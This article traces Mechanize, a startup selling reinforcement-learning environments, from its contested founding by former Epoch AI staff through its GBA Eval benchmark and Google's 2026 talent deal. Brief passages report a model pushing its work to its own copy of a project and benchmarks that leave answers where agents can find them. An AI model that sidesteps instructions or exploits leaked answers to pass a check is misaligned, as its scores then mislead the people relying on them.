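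Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that Mechanize's founders had clearly presented safety as a priority. As evidence he quoted a comment from three months earlier in which Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he took AI risks "seriously" and thought them worth preparing for. Sevilla did not join Mechanize, so the comment is better evidence of how Epoch presented itself than of what Barnett, Besiroglu or Erdil believed. Barnett had argued against the usual case for AI risk on the EA Forum for years, and the podcast he recorded with Erdil before the launch left little doubt about either man's views.

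Besiroglu's position was more awkward because, as associate director from the beginning, he had some responsibility for Epoch's public image, including its appeal for funds on the EA Forum in early 2023. One commenter noted that Epoch had then been raising money to last until September 2025, and asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent money. But the donors had paid for data and forecasts, and Epoch had delivered them. There is no evidence that any grant required Epoch's researchers to stay out of the AI industry afterwards.

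Leong wanted such institutes to be more careful about whom they hired and thereby empowered. Below Leong's post, Yarrow Bouchard objected that an institute can't welcome diverse views and also make sure that nobody leaves to start an AI company. Bouchard argued that if it hired only people who believed in short AI timelines and high risk, its forecasts would repeat the beliefs it had hired for. David Mathers pointed out that some people expect AI to take a long time and still consider it dangerous, but agreed that the two aims were in tension. An Epoch employee warned of an "intellectual bubble".

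Others proposed a professional norm like those that stop doctors and lawyers from misusing what they learn at work. Such a norm could work for specific secrets, but a general duty never to use knowledge against the interests of those who shared it would be harder to defend. One commenter noted that former OpenAI employees have used their experience to criticise the company's approach to safety. Few people worried about AI would want them to need OpenAI's approval to do so.

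### Epoch's benchmarks and Habryka's question

Dyos also quoted an X user who took the launch as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on advanced AI. In one sense it had, because Epoch published most of its research for anyone to use. A more serious possibility was that the founders had taken unpublished material.

Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. This matters because Epoch was a nonprofit and Besiroglu was one of its senior managers. If a charity lets its managers take a valuable asset into their own company for free, its donors have in effect paid for a gift to those managers. A fair price set by people with no stake in the company would largely remove that problem, but not the objection to acceleration.

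Epoch does not appear to have answered Habryka in public, and no evidence has emerged that Mechanize used Epoch's benchmarks. Mechanize was unlikely to have used FrontierMath, since OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and mathematics has little in common with office work. But Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* also mentions pilot benchmarks related to software, and the institute had been developing one for computer use, both of which were much closer to Mechanize's business. Even if the founders took no files, they left with experience of designing such tests, which Epoch could hardly have charged them for because they had gained it as part of their paid work there.

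### Sevilla's position

Sevilla wrote in the EA Forum discussion that he was staying at Epoch as its director. He said he had helped start the institute to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. On balance, he supported faster AI development. He worried about the concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, but not much about a violent takeover by AI.

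He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff held a variety of others, which he thought helped them work out what would happen. He also pointed out that people who disagreed with him relied on Epoch's research, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes quickly and perhaps disastrously, and *Situational Awareness*, an essay series predicting superintelligence within about a decade. This is a good defence of Epoch's usefulness, but it doesn't address the complaint that Epoch had raised money from people who expected a different outlook.

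The argument became more heated over a post on X in which Sevilla said he "selfishly" wanted his friends and family to benefit from AI. He explained that explosive growth in 10 years instead of 20 might make a large difference to his older relatives. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if the delay cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead. He said he would seriously consider the delay if it made the risk 100 times smaller, though he did not think humanity faced such a choice.

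Some commenters saw this as a rejection of EA's principle that everyone's welfare counts equally. Jeff Kaufman replied that he could not recall anyone in EA demanding that people care as much about strangers as about those they love. Another commenter, Jason, thought that people working on AI might have a stricter duty, like politicians, who must not favour their own mothers when voting on a law. But AI could hardly help Sevilla's relatives without helping many other people their age, so his hypothetical choice was between people alive now, especially older ones, and those who would live after them. Barnett's case for acceleration depends on the same choice.

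Epoch lost some trust over the launch. In February 2026 Leong wrote that he was surprised nobody had funded a competitor that could be trusted with sensitive findings about AI progress. He added that Epoch was still his "go-to-source in many cases". JoshYou, an Epoch employee, replied that seven other organisations already did overlapping work and that he would welcome more.

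## The company from mid-2025 to the Google deal of 2026

Six weeks after the launch, the founders chose software engineering as the profession to start with. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) proposed training models first on records of professionals at work and then through RL. The order matters because a model that fails every attempt at a task gets the same score each time, which gives the training algorithm nothing to compare. The founders blamed the narrowness of RL-trained models on a shortage of rich and varied environments, not on the algorithms. They wrote that the environments of the time were so crude that the link between a model and the chat program Slack did not support search or notifications.

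Mechanize began with software because it suits RL, since a script can run a program and check whether it works, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. The founders acknowledged that a script can't easily tell whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether it is what a customer with only a vague idea wanted. They would count the profession as fully automated only when technology companies no longer needed anyone with software expertise, which would take an AI able to do nearly everything a person does at a computer. AI might therefore start to automate software engineering before most other office professions and finish after nearly all of them.

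By this definition, the founders had narrowed their product much more than their goal. Mechanize now says on its website that it sells RL environments to the leading AI laboratories. It describes software engineering as its current focus and says its long-term goal is still to automate "all valuable work in the economy".

The founders did not expect programmers to lose their jobs immediately. They pointed out that compilers already write nearly all machine code, and that employment in software had grown for 25 years while libraries took over more of the work. On its recruitment page, Mechanize tells applicants that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents, because "humans writing code is too slow". Yet the company kept hiring, which fits the founders' short-term forecast. Renata's job advertisement *Software Engineer at Mechanize, Inc*, from when the company had about 20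 staff, offers a base salary of $350,000. By August 2026 the company employed about 35 people. In the longer term, the founders expected engineers to move into management and planning, but only until AI could do those jobs too.

### Making and pricing the tasks

In June 2025 the founders proposed a way to produce training tasks in bulk. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had gained many abilities from a huge and varied collection of text, without separate training for each. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expected the same to happen with reinforcement learning (RL) once developers trained models across thousands of different environments. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years at five minutes each. The founders estimated that, to use as much computation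 on RL as the largest models used in their initial training, developers would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years.

The founders suggested "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write its own version. A grader checks whether the two programs behave identically. Existing software is plentiful, and a model that copies a large program has to follow instructions exactly and recover from its own mistakes. The founders conceded that good tests would still be hard to write and that engineers seldom need exact copies. They also doubted that the method would teach models management, or planning outside software.

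Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued for quality over quantity. They estimated that training a model on a single task would soon cost $480 per run, assuming 64 attempts that each produce 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at $15 per million tokens. Five runs would bring the total to $2,400. A laboratory that paid only $100 for the task would waste expensive computation on poor material, so the founders predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

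The $15 was the price xAI charged customers for its model Grok 4. A developer's costs are lower, and if they were a third of the price, the total would be $800. It also doesn't follow that a laboratory should spend about as much on a task as on the computation. To adapt the founders' own comparison, good tyres are worth buying for a fast car, but they cost less than the engine.

Mechanize's costs suggest that it needed to charge high prices. According to its recruitment page, an engineer takes about a week to build a task, and a week of the advertised base salary is about $6,700. A price of a few thousand dollars would not cover that salary unless Mechanize sold the same task to several laboratories. The company does not publish its prices.

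Engineers spend most of the week on the grader, which combines ordinary software tests with a list of criteria that a second language model applies. The tests are reliable but require the engineer to spell out too much in the prompt, while the model's judgements are flexible but vary between runs. In one of the company's examples of a bad task, the prompt told a model to push its finished work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed the work there, but the grader checked only the original and gave it zero. Mechanize prefers failures that expose a real weakness, such as settling an important design question without asking the people affected. Grading such failures partly addresses the problem of grading the vaguer parts of office work.

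Building tasks this way is also slow. If each of the 35 employees built one task a week, and each task represented a month of human work, Mechanize would produce about 150 years of work annually and need more than 60 years to reach 10,000 years of work. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* names eight other suppliers and says there are many more, and Mechanize had begun to use AI to build parts of its tasks. Even so, the industry could hardly reach the June target with tasks built to the August standard unless AI did most of the work.

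In *Sweatshop data is over*, Mechanize described experts' knowledge as the new "bottleneck to further AI progress" and expected data work to stop being a low-status job for people in poor countries. TIME's technology correspondent, Perrigo (2025), doubted in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* that low-paid digital labour was about to disappear.

### The argument from inevitability

Critics had objected in the spring that the company would speed up dangerous AI, and in October 2025 the founders published their fullest defence of the mission. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that developers can't really choose between tools that help workers and agents that replace them, because someone will build the agents anyway. It argues that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the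 same way of making aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The paper also argues that societies developed in similar ways without contact. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

The founders then discussed technologies that governments have held back. They argued that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning, they said, might take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, so its absence after one generation proves little. They expected full automation to pay off quickly, giving the example of a factory that could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, while a person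 with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time.

This argument is stronger on whether full automation will come than on when. The Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled carts in 1519, thousands of years after Europeans had both, so even technologies that look inevitable can arrive very late. The founders allowed that delay might be possible, and many of their critics wanted it. The telephone is an awkward example for anyone who wants to speed up AI, because without Bell the world would have had Gray's version at about the same time. If AI resembles the telephone, Mechanize could neither do much harm by accelerating it nor bring many cures forward.

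The founders justified haste by pointing to those cures, relief from chronic pain, and new kinds of enjoyment. They did not discuss the risk of an AI takeover or who would own the machines. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, rejected their "total technological determinism" and argued that people can still develop some technologies before others.

### GBA Eval

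Mechanize keeps its commercial tasks confidential, but in May 2026 it publicly released a similar one. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026), in *Introducing GBA Eval*, asked coding agents to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that lets a computer run games made for Nintendo's old handheld console. The agent has to write the emulator from scratch in the programming language Rust and make it run in a web browser. The agent has 24 hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

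Yang and colleagues were dissatisfied with existing coding benchmarks. OpenAI had examined some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, and found that nearly 60% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. Other benchmarks make models look better than they are, for instance by leaving the answer in a project's history, where an agent can find it.

They chose the Game Boy Advance because the console itself has no clock and no source of randomness, so what happens in a game depends entirely on which buttons the player presses and when. The engineers recorded sequences of presses that, for example, complete the first few levels. The grader feeds the same presses to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, a highly accurate open-source emulator, and compares the two pictures frame by frame. The console shows about 60 frames a second, so five minutes of play allows about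 18,000 comparisons. According to the website of Epoch AI, which now tracks its former employees' benchmark, these replays count most towards the score. The rest of the score comes from tests of hardware behaviour and sound.

CodeSOTA, a website that compares benchmarks, lists the best public results for ten models:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 49% |
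| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 0% |

The large gaps make the task useful for telling these models apart, but it is still only one task. Yang and colleagues warned that the ranking might not reflect general skill in software engineering, and their caution seems right, since Sonnet beats Opus here despite being Anthropic's smaller model. Models may also have seen the code of open-source emulators in training, so they may draw on it even when told to write an emulator from scratch.

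GBA Eval is a good example of replication training, and its grading is ingenious. But the grading works because every frame has an exact right answer, so GBA Eval offers no evidence that Mechanize could grade work without one.

### The funding round and the Google deal

凤凰网 reported that Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. If the valuation included the new money, the round's investors received less than 2% of the company. By then the backers included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, along with Friedman, Collison and Patel from the original list.

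Google's low scores on GBA Eval reflected a wider problem, as developers were choosing coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google wanted to catch up. On 5 August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize, according to PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*. Four people familiar with the talks valued the deal at more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's account of the report. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to evaluate and develop its models and would license the startup's technology on a non-exclusive basis. Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep ownership of its technology. Both companies declined to comment.

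This was a talent and licence deal, in which a large company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup. Such deals attract less antitrust scrutiny than takeovers. Google had made one with the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, for a reported $2.4 billion, and another with the chatbot company Character AI in 2024.

The reported $1.5 billion was three times Mechanize's April valuation, but a valuation is only the price of all a company's shares. The Next Web noted that the $1.5 billion covered the whole arrangement and might include licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors. Jeff Dean, one of Mechanize's first backers, had left Google to start his own company days before the talks became public.

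The deal was complete by September, according to another Business Insider report summarised in 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly followed him there. The recruits work mainly on mid-training, which comes between a model's initial training on vast amounts of text and the final stage, which usually includes RL. Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business.

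The final terms are less certain. 新浪网 says they are public but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, and the description of the licence as non-exclusive also dates from August. Neither company appears to have announced the terms. It is also unclear where Barnett and Erdil went. 新浪网 mentions the loss of the "founding team" but names only Besiroglu.

A non-exclusive licence would leave Mechanize free to sell to Google's rivals, but those rivals would be discussing their models' weaknesses with a company whose former chief executive works for a competitor. Mechanize has also lost roughly a third of its staff. Besiroglu used to supply the developers of frontier models and now works for one. His move is unlikely to reassure people who thought he was speeding up AI.

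### The Remote Labor Index

When the founders launched Mechanize, they considered AI models too unreliable for most ordinary work. Test results six months later supported this view. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

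That score is for agents from October 2025. Yang and colleagues wrote that by May 2026 many users had noticed a major jump in capability across recent generations of models. The 2.5% score therefore supports the founders' description of AI in 2025 but can't show whether that description still holds.

Even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could do the same share of jobs. A freelance project starts with a brief and ends with something the client can inspect. An employee also needs the abilities the founders had stressed: deciding what to do next, remembering what colleagues agreed last month and coping with interruptions. A client who couldn't predict an agent's failures would also have to check every project, unless the agent matched the professional nearly every time.

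A higher score also would not show that Mechanize had caused the improvement. The company has not named the laboratories that bought its environments, and developers also use other suppliers, build their own environments and improve their training methods. Mechanize's known tasks are in software, so they would help a model produce a building plan or an animation only if the skills carried over. To measure the company's contribution, a laboratory would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with Mechanize's tasks and one without, and compare their scores.
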